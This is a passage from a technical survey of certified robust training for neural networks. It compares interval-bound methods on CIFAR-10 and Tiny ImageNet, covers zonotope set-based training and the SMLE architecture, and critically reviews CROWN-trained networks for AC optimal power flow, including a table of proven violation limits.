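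On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Balauca and colleagues measured 53.8% for MTL-IBP and 45.4% for plain interval training on the same network. Such mixtures still usually use interval arithmetic to compute the bound. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) attributes this to its favourable optimisation properties, and notes that tighter bounds are preferred for verification.

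The size of the improvement from these mixtures depends on how carefully researchers tune the older methods. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) ran an automated search over the settings of interval training, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP, with 300 trials for each method on each benchmark. They then compared the resulting trade-offs between certified accuracy and accuracy on unperturbed images.

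At small perturbations (2/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1/255 on Tiny ImageNet), the mixtures clearly performed best. SABR did best when accuracy on unperturbed images mattered more, and MTL-IBP when certified accuracy did. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, each of the four methods achieved some of the best trade-offs between the two accuracies, and the researchers found only marginal improvement since the introduction of interval training.

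Their tuned settings for CROWN-IBP suggest that a tighter bound helps more when perturbations are small. During training, this method can shift weight from the tighter CROWN-IBP bound to the plain interval bound. On CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy at 2/255 came from keeping more weight on the tighter bound until the end, while at 8/255 that weight had to fall almost to zero. Balauca and colleagues found the same difference between small and large perturbations with another method.

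The published numbers in this field are probably too high. Researchers commonly tune settings on the test images, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main comparison to keep their results comparable. When they tuned on separate images instead, every method's trade-offs became worse. Verifying these networks is also still slow. Checking the MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and left the comparison between methods unchanged.

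The 2026 verification competition included a benchmark called Challenging Certified Training. For one of its questions, Ladner and colleagues list a time for only one tool, 481 seconds.

### Shaping the whole output set

The methods discussed so far take the gradient of a single worst-case value. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2024) instead encloses all the network's possible outputs in a zonotope and computes a different gradient for each point in it. Part of the loss depends on the zonotope's position, to promote accuracy, and part on its size, to promote robustness. The gradients for size point towards the centre, so a training step shrinks the zonotope.

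This addresses a weakness that exact verifiers share with most certified training, where only one output or bound determines the training step. It also favours networks that are easy to verify, because a small enclosure leaves a verifier with little approximation error. Koller and colleagues aim for networks that a polynomial-time method can verify without branching, and report performance competitive with other robust training methods. Their enclosures are much tighter than intervals. Training with zonotopes worked poorly in the comparison by Jovanović and colleagues, but that comparison used them only to bound the worst case.

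One can also build the bound into the network. *SMLE* (Francobaldi and Lombardi, 2025) passes the outputs of the last hidden layer through a clipping step that keeps each one between two simple trainable functions of the input. A verifier can then ignore the rest of the network and check only the clipping functions and the final linear layer. For requirements that consist of linear inequalities, a MILP finds the point in this simplified description that violates them most. A second, easier program then makes the smallest change to the final layer's weights that repairs the stored counterexamples.

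No gradient passes through the MILP, and the MILP's size hardly depends on the size of the main network. If the repair loop finishes without finding a counterexample, the network is provably safe. The networks were slightly less accurate than networks that rely on a separate program to correct every prediction, but they need no such correction when in use.

### Power grids without MILPs

The two engineers who had trained neural networks for power grids on exact worst-case violations later joined a group that replaced the MILP with CROWN. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's networks for grids of 57 to 793 nodes. The group considered exact solves too slow to repeat at every training step, so its training loss includes CROWN's upper bound on the violation, averaged over all the generators, nodes and lines the loss covers.

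They trained two kinds of network. One predicts the generators' output and voltage settings, from which a conventional solver computes the state of the grid. The other predicts the voltage at every node. Currents and power flows are calculated from these voltages, so CROWN can bound them too. Power is a product of voltage and current, which is not piecewise linear, so the researchers enclose each product between linear functions. These enclosures are tighter when the ranges of the voltages and currents are narrower, so training penalises voltage and current violations from epoch 50 and adds the generator penalties only at epoch 300, when those ranges have shrunk.

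After training, they ran α,β-CROWN in a binary search for the smallest violation limit that it could prove. For the networks that predict voltages, the largest violations of the generators' active power limits were as follows, in the normalised units that power engineers use:

| Grid nodes | Proven limit, standard training | Proven limit, CROWN training | Largest on test samples, standard | Largest on test samples, CROWN | Increase in training time |
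|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 68.9 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 12% |
| 118 | 71.0 | 2.32 | 1.21 | 1.48 | 14% |
| 300 | 171.9 | 17.2 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 34% |
| 793 | 3,820 | 4.66 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 42% |

Proven limits on line overloads fell to zero on the smallest grid and by a factor of at least seven on the others. For the networks that predict generator settings, the proven limits on generator power fell by 45% to 89%. The paper's text gives the smallest reduction as 55%, but its table shows about 45%. Training these networks took about as long as before, while the earlier MILP-based training had taken more than ten times as long as standard training.

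The proven limits overstate how much safer the networks became. They are upper bounds from searches that ran for at most 100 or 300 seconds, and Giraud and colleagues attribute the very large values for standard networks partly to loose bounds and searches that ended early. The true worst case could be between 0.75 and 3,820 for the standard 793-node network, and between 0.76 and 4.66 for the CROWN-trained one. Violations on the 5,000 test samples hardly changed. CROWN training made the networks much easier to bound, but these figures do not show how far it lowered the true worst case.

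The researchers interpret the results more favourably, as evidence that the network learns the physically feasible states more precisely. But one of their own measures suggests otherwise on the largest grid, where the match between predicted and actual demand at individual nodes fell from 89.5% to 84.9% for active power and from 81.7% to 72.0% for reactive power.

They did not compare CROWN with interval bounds, so the experiment does not show whether the paradox holds for power grids. It does show that training with a loss that has jumps and high sensitivity can still reduce proven violations by a factor of ten or more. The remaining generator violations matter less than the voltage ones, because an operator can cap a generator's setting but cannot directly control the voltages at the nodes. On the 793-node grid, the proven limit on voltage violations fell from 53 to 0.35, which the researchers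 say may still be too high for widespread use.
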